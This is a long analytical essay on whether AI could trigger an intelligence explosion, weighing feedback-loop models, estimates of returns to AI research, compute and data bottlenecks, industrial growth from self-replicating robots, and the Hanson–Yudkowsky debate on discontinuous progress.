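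The hardware figures have some basis in known physics, but the software figure is much less well founded. It is based on the assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 calculations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human's learning. The further factor of 10^7 has no comparable reference point, and the essay gives it a very wide range of uncertainty.

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI laboratories can record their own researchers doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and because testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

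The division into three loops is partly for convenience. A factory can often print a new Nvidia design without delay, but a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first, and a discovery in materials science may take far longer to reach a chip. A sceptic could argue that each loop will therefore move only as fast as its slowest part. Forethought replies that the slow parts contribute only a little to progress, and that AI will shorten their delays once the fast parts have made it more capable. The second reply works only if the fast parts don't run out of improvements too early.

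### The three explosions

The loops would probably start in order and keep running, so Forethought defines three cumulative explosions. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three.

| Explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible increase in effective compute |
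|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | about 90% | 10^23, or 10^32 with all the sun's energy |

These percentages apply only if AI has already taken over all the work in the relevant loops, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The 90% is therefore not the overall chance that a full-stack explosion will happen.

Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, meaning that the returns ratio r is above 1. For chip technology, the historical record suggests that each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings in the number of calculations a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in robot design raises r above 1, unless scarce materials lower it again.

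Forethought also gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, and the chip production loop 80%. If the three loops' chances were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one of software and chip technology accelerates, and a 96.5% chance that at least one of all three does. The essay's combined figures are lower, at 75% and 90%, which makes sense if the loops tend to fail together, for example because ideas run out everywhere at once. But loops that are too weak to accelerate alone may still do so together, which should raise the combined figures. Forethought calls all its numbers very rough, and they are best read as a ranking.

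The essay's estimate of the maximum speed is even rougher. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. If it doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days, about a hundred times as fast. Forethought thinks this is conceivable and points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so the number of fly brains, within days. It concedes that a fly's brain, unlike a computer chip, can't run arbitrary programs. The comparison shows that some computing machinery can physically multiply that fast, but it doesn't show that chip factories could.

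Three scenarios illustrate how the loops might combine:

- **Gradual.** The software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up over years, until effective compute doubles in months or less.
- **Bumpy.** A software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then fades. The hardware loops later start a second acceleration, slowly at first.
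- **Rapid.** A software explosion raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and construction so much that the hardware loops take over before progress visibly slows.

Each type of explosion would also involve different countries. A software explosion could happen inside one American company. An AI-technology explosion would depend on the semiconductor industries of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

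### How loops that fade alone can explode together

An invented example shows why the combination matters. Let S be the level of AI software and H the level of its hardware, both starting at 1. Suppose that their proportional growth rates are

(1/S) × dS/dt = S^(−0.3) H^(0.5)

(1/H) × dH/dt = S^(0.5) H^(−0.3)

The negative powers mean that each technology gets harder to improve as it advances, and the positive powers mean progress in each speeds up the other.

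If H stays at 1, the first equation becomes dS/dt = S^0.7. The exponent is below 1, so software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If S and H improve together, they stay equal, and the equation becomes dS/dt = S^1.2, which has a finite-time singularity.

| Time | Software with hardware fixed | Software when both improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 98 |
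| 4 | 13.8 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 21 | infinite |

When both technologies advance by 1%, growing difficulty lowers each growth rate by about 0.3%, but the other technology's advance raises it by about 0.5%. A pair of equations like this explodes if the product of the two positive powers (here 0.25) exceeds the product of the sizes of the two negative ones (0.09). A weak effect in either direction can therefore prevent an explosion. For example, if the power for hardware's effect on software stayed at 0.5 but the power for software's effect on hardware were only 0.1, the product would be 0.05 and growth would slow.

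The network model of Davidson and colleagues combines this kind of technological feedback with an economic loop, in which technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

The economic loop can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If the two positive powers in the example are 0.2 instead of 0.5, growth slows even when software and hardware improve together. But if firms spend part of the extra output on research, and this adds 0.1 to all four powers, the negative powers become −0.2 and the positive ones 0.3, and the model reaches infinity at time 10.

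Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation of their model to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and automation in the other sectors is 5%, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. A little automation elsewhere can matter this much if software is close to sustaining its own growth. In the invented example, if software's negative power were −0.05 instead of −0.3, software would need to help hardware with a power of only just over 0.03 to cause an explosion. But an explosion that near the threshold would take a very long time to arrive, so the six-year figure depends on how far above the threshold the real economy would be.

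That distance is hard to infer from past trends, because people did nearly all the research behind them. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but this leaves open whether it will. Tom Davidson worked on both this model and the Forethought essay, so their similar conclusions don't independently confirm each other.

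"Coupled feedback loops" is a more accurate name for this structure than "nested singularities", which suggests that each loop has its own prediction horizon. The loops are nested in that several software cycles fit into one cycle of chip technology, and several of those fit into the time needed to build a factory. But in the coupled equations, software and hardware reach infinity on the same date, so there is only one mathematical singularity. If the delays can't shrink towards zero, Ord's theorem rules out even that one. The two bursts of progress in the bumpy scenario happen one after the other, so they aren't nested.

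### Robots that build robots

The chip production loop could be part of a larger "industrial explosion," in which robots build factories that build more robots. Damon Binder gives the basic reason to expect one in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Firms can manufacture machines but not workers, so the supply of workers has always limited production. If AI and robots could do every job, that limit would disappear.

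*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out, then replaces the workers with robots and computers. Finally, he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

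If factories run as intensively as they would in a national emergency, output grows at a rate of about 0.79 a year and doubles in ten or eleven months. The cost of robots hardly slows this growth, because a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour almost around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing needs both cost ten times as much, and factories run only as intensively as they do today, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

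These figures are for an economy that makes mostly machinery and metal and sells nothing to consumers. If people consume a moderate share of the output, doubling takes about two years. The present economy would also need several years to change its mix of industries.

One reader of the post asked who would buy all this output, since people don't want a new car every other day. Others answered that governments might expand industry for an arms race, or that owners might build for ideological reasons. Demand therefore needn't run out, but Binder's calculation of how fast an automated economy could grow would describe actual growth only if someone wanted it to grow that fast.

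*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) gives a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time, assuming no new technology but allowing firms to switch to other existing or past methods. They could leave out offices and drivers' cabs, build cheap machines that wear out quickly, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robot labour costs almost nothing. Binder is most confident about the savings from removing things that only human workers need, and less confident about the durability of cheaper machines.

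An engineer who commented on Part 3 had estimated a doubling time of about five weeks if machines and products were five times smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at small sizes. He noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. His figure is closer to Hanson's estimate that factories could duplicate their own mass in a few weeks, but it relies on rough scaling laws, whereas Binder uses records of actual industries.

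Even at Binder's faster rates, growth is exponential as long as production methods stay the same. Output would double more than twenty times as fast as it does today, which would be a new growth mode in Hanson's sense but not a finite-time singularity. Further acceleration would have to come from better technology, through the software and chip technology loops.

### Factories, energy, materials and experiments

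Construction takes time, and the delay matters more as growth gets faster. Binder illustrates this with a one-sector economy. Let r₀ be the growth rate if new equipment could start work at once, and T the delay before it does. The actual growth rate g then satisfies

g = r₀e^(−gT)

The table applies this equation to two economies.

| Doubling time with no delay | With a three-month delay | With a two-year delay |
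|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.9 months | 24 months |
| 3 months | 4.7 months | 12 months |

Output can double every year despite a two-year delay, because firms can start new factories before the earlier ones are finished. But the delay takes away much of the benefit of better equipment. In the last column, equipment that reproduces itself four times as fast only halves the doubling time.

Binder's estimates assume short delays. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and he thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months. Since builders commit materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time. With delays of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment, his original doubling time rises to about 13 months. His later estimates for a fully automated economy also remove all the time firms now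 spend waiting for permits, a change that depends more on governments than on better AI.

The early stages would probably be much slower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The tightest constraint on parts is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing output would supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

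Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so robots would still be a small part of the workforce. These figures don't contradict Binder's, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. But the figures suggest that the industrial loop would need several years of ordinary manufacturing before it could supply much of its own labour.

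Chip factories could be a more serious obstacle. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling the whole economy. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that firms can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. But he said he had not studied the industry in detail, and that his tables might not show a bottleneck inside a larger sector. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chips, which don't need the most advanced lithography machines. This might work for robots, but it is less helpful for an intelligence explosion, which needs as much computing power as possible. Binder's average over 398 industries is therefore weak evidence about the speed of Forethought's chip production loop.

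A growing economy would have to move away from fossil fuels, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that economies running on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, grow more slowly than one running on fossil fuels, even after allowing for the rising cost of extraction. A reader objected that the four hours of battery storage assumed for solar power is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the estimate of growth on solar power is probably too high. Future cost reductions would narrow the gap, but these estimates assume fixed technology.

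Metals look like a smaller problem. As miners turn to poorer deposits of copper, nickel, lead and zinc, Binder expects them to need two to three times as much equipment for the same output over the first several doublings. This would add only about a week to the economy's doubling time, because mining these metals takes a small share of all equipment. Rarer metals might be harder to supply. One commenter calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy, though users would economise as prices rose. In a July 2026 interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder maintains that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier.

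The need for physical experiments mainly affects the chip technology loop. Forethought estimates that chip performance per dollar has historically doubled five times for each doubling of research, counting laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. AI would at first increase only the thinking. If thinking and equipment contributed equally and could partly replace each other, doubling the thinking alone would double performance per dollar about two and a half times, still well above the threshold of one. If researchers could learn nothing more without additional experiments, extra thinking would soon stop helping. Forethought accepts that its estimate should be lower for this reason but still thinks a return above one is likely.

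Some physical steps also take time, however clever the designers are. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip factory has to run for a while before most of its chips work. Binder includes minimum times for such steps in his more detailed estimates, based on the fastest cases that industry has demonstrated. Better technology might shorten them further, but each change to the process would need testing in a working factory.

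## Returns to AI research and the bottlenecks that limit them

Whether the software loop would accelerate by itself depends mainly on the returns ratio r, which economists estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months while effort doubles every year, each doubling of effort comes with two doublings of efficiency, so r is 2. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this shortcut applies when both growth rates are steady.

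### Dividing progress by effort

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues made the best-known calculations of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, r was only about 0.3. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but the gains in chip research were large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

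AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, neither of which can be discovered again. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This shows only that β is above zero, not that it is larger than λ.

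In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating r, from simple division to Bayesian statistics. They found an r of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test and record each change. The Stockfish data are unusually clean, but chess programs are a narrow case, and estimates for several other kinds of software are above 1.

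Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at AI more broadly in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first collected estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles:

- The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.
- For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.
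- The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of this.

Eth and Davidson chose six months as a compromise between the two language-model figures. They compared this with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency is probably growing faster, so r is probably above 1. They also thought new abilities had contributed more to AI's usefulness than efficiency had, but found no good way to measure those abilities.

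The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The table divides each efficiency trend by those two rates.

| Efficiency doubles every | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.75 | 0.47 |
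| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The highest estimate in the table is seven times the lowest. None of the estimates is sound, because most of the efficiency trends come from earlier years than the staff figures, and total staff includes people who do no research. But the table shows why competent people can reach opposite conclusions from similar data.

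Counting staff alone also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends averaging the growth rates of all the inputs, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. Suppose that staff double every year, computing power for research quadruples, and laboratories spend 70% of the money on computing. Research effort then grows by 1.7 doublings a year instead of one. If efficiency doubles every six months, the estimate of r falls from 2.0 to about 1.2, and if it doubles every eight months, r is about 0.9.

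### GovAI's central estimate

The GovAI analysis has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so its agreement with their earlier work is not independent confirmation. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less.

This definition does not require r to be above 1. Full automation would begin with a single large jump in research labour, and GovAI expects the equivalent of millions of researchers where thousands work now. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1.01, r is only 0.69, but a thousandfold increase in labour would still multiply the pace of progress by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, the next thousandfold gain would take about seven weeks instead of five years, even though progress would be slowing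 throughout. Critics dispute the calculation's two assumptions, that λ stays the same across a thousandfold increase in labour and that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not get in the way.

GovAI's central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. According to Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, GovAI's analysis relies on historical data from three subfields of AI research, where the central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. If such returns continued after full automation, progress would become ten times faster than it is now in about a year and a half.

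That forecast is sensitive to r even within the range of central estimates. In the next table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling of efficiency is assumed to take 4.5 months.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31 months | about 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 9 months | about 13-fold |

A low r delays the acceleration and means that software has to improve much further before the acceleration becomes large. If software could improve at most ten-thousandfold, the process in the first row would end before progress became ten times as fast, while the case in the last row would hardly change.

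Dividing growth rates also gives only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, r would still be 1.39, but the singularity in the model would take twice as long to arrive. Estimating λ and β separately requires a record in which the growth of research effort changed noticeably, and AI records are short.

The GovAI paper gives three reasons why the true r could differ from existing estimates. The first is that those estimates use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it runs trained models. According to the paper, nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

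Second, researchers made these software gains while computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains that look like the result of research may have come from larger computers. This might also help explain why the estimate of λ is above 1. If computing power and the number of researchers grew together, an estimate that counts only researchers will attribute to them some gains that came from computing power.

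The third doubt is about the economic model behind the estimates. Economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent a year, but growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

### Efficiency at what scale?

An algorithm's advantage can depend on how much computing power is used. The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, gives large gains over older designs in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models to measure their effects, and added published estimates for others. Together, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the move to transformers and appeared only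 at large scale.

A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is a doubling about every nine months, while a hundredfold gain over the same period is a doubling about every twenty months. Using the second figure would make the estimate of r less than half as high. In December 2025, Aaron Scher argued for a much higher rate of perhaps 60-fold a year, or a doubling about every two months. He was measuring "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computing power needed to match an ability that a leading model already has. His figure probably overstates how fast a self-improving leader would advance, because only followers can train on the outputs of stronger models.

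Tadepalli's simulations, published in October 2026, account for this uncertainty, and a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of them. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than all the other parameters combined. The 49% figure is best read as a sign that the historical data cannot settle whether an explosion would occur.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This is hard to reconcile with GovAI's central estimate, even allowing for their different models. Naam says better data could change his conclusion and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

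### Whether researchers can replace computing power

All the estimates so far cover a period in which laboratories acquired both more researchers and more chips. In a software intelligence explosion, only the number of researchers would increase. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

In the earlier example with two inputs, r was about 1.2 when all research effort doubled, but labour accounted for only 30% of that effort. If the same weights describe how labour and computing power combine, doubling labour alone multiplies total effort by only 2^0.3, and the returns to labour are 0.3 × 1.2, or about 0.35. Growth with a fixed stock of chips would then slow sharply.

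Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights for computing power K and labour L, both starting at 1, research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so each becomes less useful without more of the other. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, output approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up from more labour |
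|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or above | no limit |

Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* presents the economists' case using a ρ of −0.2. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This would still compress years of progress into months at first, but because the speed-up could not increase further, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

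Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable computing power is, using data on research computing and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the constant-elasticity formula. In the baseline version, labour and computing power are substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a fixed number of chips. The second version accounts for the growing size of the leading models, since an experiment may be informative only near their scale. Here the two inputs are complements.

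The two answers lead to opposite forecasts, and four companies over ten years provide too little evidence to choose between them. Which answer is right depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. The history of the transformer suggests that small experiments can miss the most important advances, but many lesser improvements, such as cleaner training data, probably show up in small models too.

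Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase both inputs, and the returns in the two-input example would rise from 0.35 back to 1.2. This reply is strong for experiments that only need to reach a fixed ability. It is weaker if each new idea has to be tested at the full scale of the latest model, because a laboratory that always trains the largest model its chips allow can never run more than a few such experiments.

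More labour might also add less than the formula assumes, even with plenty of chips. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), reviews experiments in which many AI agents work together on a problem. Extra agents often solve problems faster, but their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. This conflicts with a λ of 1.40, which implies increasing returns to extra researchers. Part of the conflict may arise because solving a single hard problem differs from advancing a whole field. If AI research advances through thousands of small improvements that agents can look for separately, many agents could speed it up a great deal, even if they helped little with any single hard problem. Naam also extrapolates from about 100 agents to a billion, so his estimates for very large numbers of agents are no more reliable than the models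 he criticises.

### Time for retraining

Training a new leading model takes months, and until it is ready the old one has to do the research. Ord proved a theorem implying that a fixed training time would rule out a singularity for any value of r.

Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training. A laboratory can use a given efficiency gain to train faster or to train a better model, but cannot use all of it for both. Suppose that efficiency has risen 16-fold since a training run that took 90 days. The laboratory could train an equivalent model in under 6 days, spend another 90 days training a model with 16 times the effective computing power, or split the gain and train a model with four times the effective computing power in about 22 days.

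If laboratories always divided gains in this way, training time would halve each time efficiency quadrupled, so cycles would keep getting shorter, though more slowly than in models that ignore retraining. Improvements to an existing model or its tools also avoid most of the delay. Retraining is therefore a good reason to expect slower acceleration but less reason to expect none, at least until runs become so short that setup and checking take up most of the time.

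### Data and checks from outside

A laboratory could automate all its research and still run short of training data. Language models first trained on text written by people, who produce new text far more slowly than AI systems could use it. AI systems can generate as much text as needed, but a model that learns only from its own output has no obvious source of new knowledge.

A model trained on the output of earlier models may get worse, an effect known as model collapse. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one answer out of a thousand, and its successor trains only on a thousand of its answers. There is about a 37% chance that none of those answers contains the fact, in which case neither the successor nor later models in the series can learn it. Over many generations, rare facts disappear and errors can build up.

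In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more generally that imitation alone cannot produce improvement, because a model that perfectly learned to imitate its predecessor would be identical to it. Any change needs a test that distinguishes a better model from a merely different one. If the same family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges the results, rising scores may only reflect growing consistency between the models' outputs and their own judgments.

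But collapse depends on how developers use the generated data. Rare facts can vanish when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but the results can be very different when developers keep the original data and add to it. The share of true data also doesn't need to stay constant for errors to shrink towards zero. Suppose that each generation learns from a mixture of true data and its predecessor's output, and copies the mixture exactly. If the share of true data is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, both the share and the original error fall towards zero. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

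Outside information also does not have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues accept that an AI system could get it by running experiments, reading instruments or submitting proofs to a program that checks them. AI research is well suited to this, because a laboratory can test a new algorithm by measuring whether the resulting model solves problems it has not seen before. Model collapse therefore rules out a closed loop of imitation, but not AI systems that invent and test training methods.

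Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models on predicting sequences of digits produced by small programs, using a simple code as the baseline. An ideal predictor of the kind they describe could fall at most 3.3 bits behind that code, but after 24 digits the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. This is fair evidence against the claim that language models approximate ideal prediction. It is much less relevant to self-improvement, because the largest model had 35 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have, and the test did not involve improving a learning algorithm. Zenil and colleagues regard recent systems that write and run programs as better candidates, though still limited.

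The need for outside checks may still slow progress. AI systems can now propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them, so testing is likely to take up a growing share of the work. Testing whether a model writes correct code takes seconds, but testing whether it gives a company good advice might take years. A software intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are extraordinarily good at tasks with quick and reliable tests, while improving much more slowly at others.

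### Tasks that resist automation

The usual condition, r above 1, assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to choose the research questions or approve each large experiment, they might become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. AI that did 99% of the work might produce results faster than researchers could judge them.

Tadepalli's model includes this problem. AI progress has two effects in it. Greater efficiency lets laboratories run more AI labour on the tasks they have already automated, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The growth of research capacity depends on whichever effect is weaker. His condition for an explosion amounts to

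λ × min(η, μ/(1 − σ)) > β

When the technology improves by 1%, effective computing power rises by η% and the human-only share of tasks falls by μ%. The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can stand in for another, and is below 1 when tasks depend on each other.

If σ is 0.5, the limit that people place on research rises fourfold each time the share of tasks that only people can do falls by half. This is because the same people can give each remaining task twice as much attention, and those tasks make up a smaller part of the whole. With η = 1, μ = 0.6, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, the weaker effect is η, the left side is 0.7, and research accelerates. If μ is only 0.3, the human tasks have the weaker effect, the left side falls to 0.42, and the explosion does not happen, however efficient the software becomes.

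This answers the simplest version of the objection, because a human bottleneck need not stop the process if it keeps shrinking quickly enough. But supporters of the explosion hypothesis must then show that automation will keep reaching the remaining tasks. Tadepalli estimates that capability progress is probably fast enough and that efficiency progress is close to the threshold. However, his evidence comes from tasks that AI has already learned to do or is now learning. The last few tasks may be harder to automate for reasons that are not visible in past trends, such as a lack of clear tests for good judgement.

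### Experiments that could settle the question

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that refitting the same historical data will not resolve these disagreements. They object, among other things, to how research effort is measured. Counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields and work that passes from universities to companies. If this outside help has grown more slowly than the laboratories' own staff, counting only staff overstates the growth of research effort and understates r.

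Ho and Whitfill concluded that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question. The most direct test of the compute bottleneck would be to give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress. A laboratory could also hold computing power fixed and vary the number of AI agents, which would help separate λ from the effect of extra chips. To test whether small experiments are enough, researchers could choose the most promising algorithms using only small models, then check how many still help in large ones.

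Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the value of known algorithms changes with scale, in tests that appeared in the same month as Ho and Whitfill's proposal. They did not test whether researchers limited to small models would have recognised the transformer's importance. The studies of parallel agents that Naam reviews vary the amount of AI labour, but mostly on fixed problems rather than on improving AI. No leading laboratory appears to have published an experiment that varied labour and computing power separately in its own research.

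Such an experiment would be expensive because a laboratory would have to deny some of its researchers chips that they could use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheaper step, in which laboratories publish how much computing power they use for experiments in each area of research and how this changes over time. Outsiders could then use this data instead of guesses to estimate how far a shortage of chips would hold back automated research.

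## Whether AI progress has been discontinuous

The returns ratio does not show whether progress will come in many small steps or in a few enormous ones, which would give people much less warning.

A discontinuity is a single step in a measured trend that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate. This definition comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A jump is "robust" if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

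Very fast growth can be continuous. Even a curve with a finite-time singularity passes through every level on its way up. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress with Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison introduces Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

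Outsiders may still experience smooth progress as a series of jumps. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could bring larger gains with each model release, leaving society no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. If capability doubled every month inside a laboratory that released a model twice a year, the public would see 64-fold steps, each the result of six months of steady progress. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* raises a broader objection, asking whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth graph, even though it doesn't make a jump in the graph more likely.

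### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about sudden jumps. Yudkowsky's main precedent for such a jump was the human brain. By his figures, people share 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago. An observer judging by that similarity would have expected chimpanzees to be nearly as good as people at exchanging ideas.

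Yudkowsky thought natural selection had worked at a steady rate throughout, but in the human line one improvement had happened to make the next possible. Understanding others might have helped our ancestors understand themselves, which helped them develop language, which created politics and rewarded cleverness. He called this a cascade and admitted the order of events was a guess.

He also expected jumps from cycles, in which a process feeds its output back into itself. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that split caused an average of k more to split. With k at 0.9994, the reaction would have risen and then levelled off, but at 1.0006 the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

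The reactor shows that a tiny change in conditions can determine whether a process runs away, as a returns ratio just above or below 1 does in the growth models. But it is a poor example of a discontinuity, because the neutron count grew steadily, doubling fourteen times over the 28 minutes Fermi let the reactor run, for a total increase of about 16,000-fold. He had also calculated beforehand which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

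Insights are a more plausible source of real jumps. An idea such as calculus makes many problems easier at once, and a better algorithm can do the same on a smaller scale. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million. But once people have found a nearly optimal method for a problem, no later idea can repeat such a gain. Hanson added that insights differ enormously in scope, with many narrow ones for every broad one.

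Yudkowsky's last main argument was that an AI system able to redesign itself would change the thing that does the research. People have accumulated knowledge faster and faster, but their brains have hardly changed since the invention of farming. He expected a discontinuity when AI systems became able to do AI theory on their own, so smooth progress before that point would be only weak evidence against his view. His view is therefore hard to test early enough for the result to be of much use.

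### Why Hanson and Christiano expect weaker versions first

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team did so for years, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. If a few key insights and a tight feedback loop were enough for a takeoff, this group should have had a good chance of achieving one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

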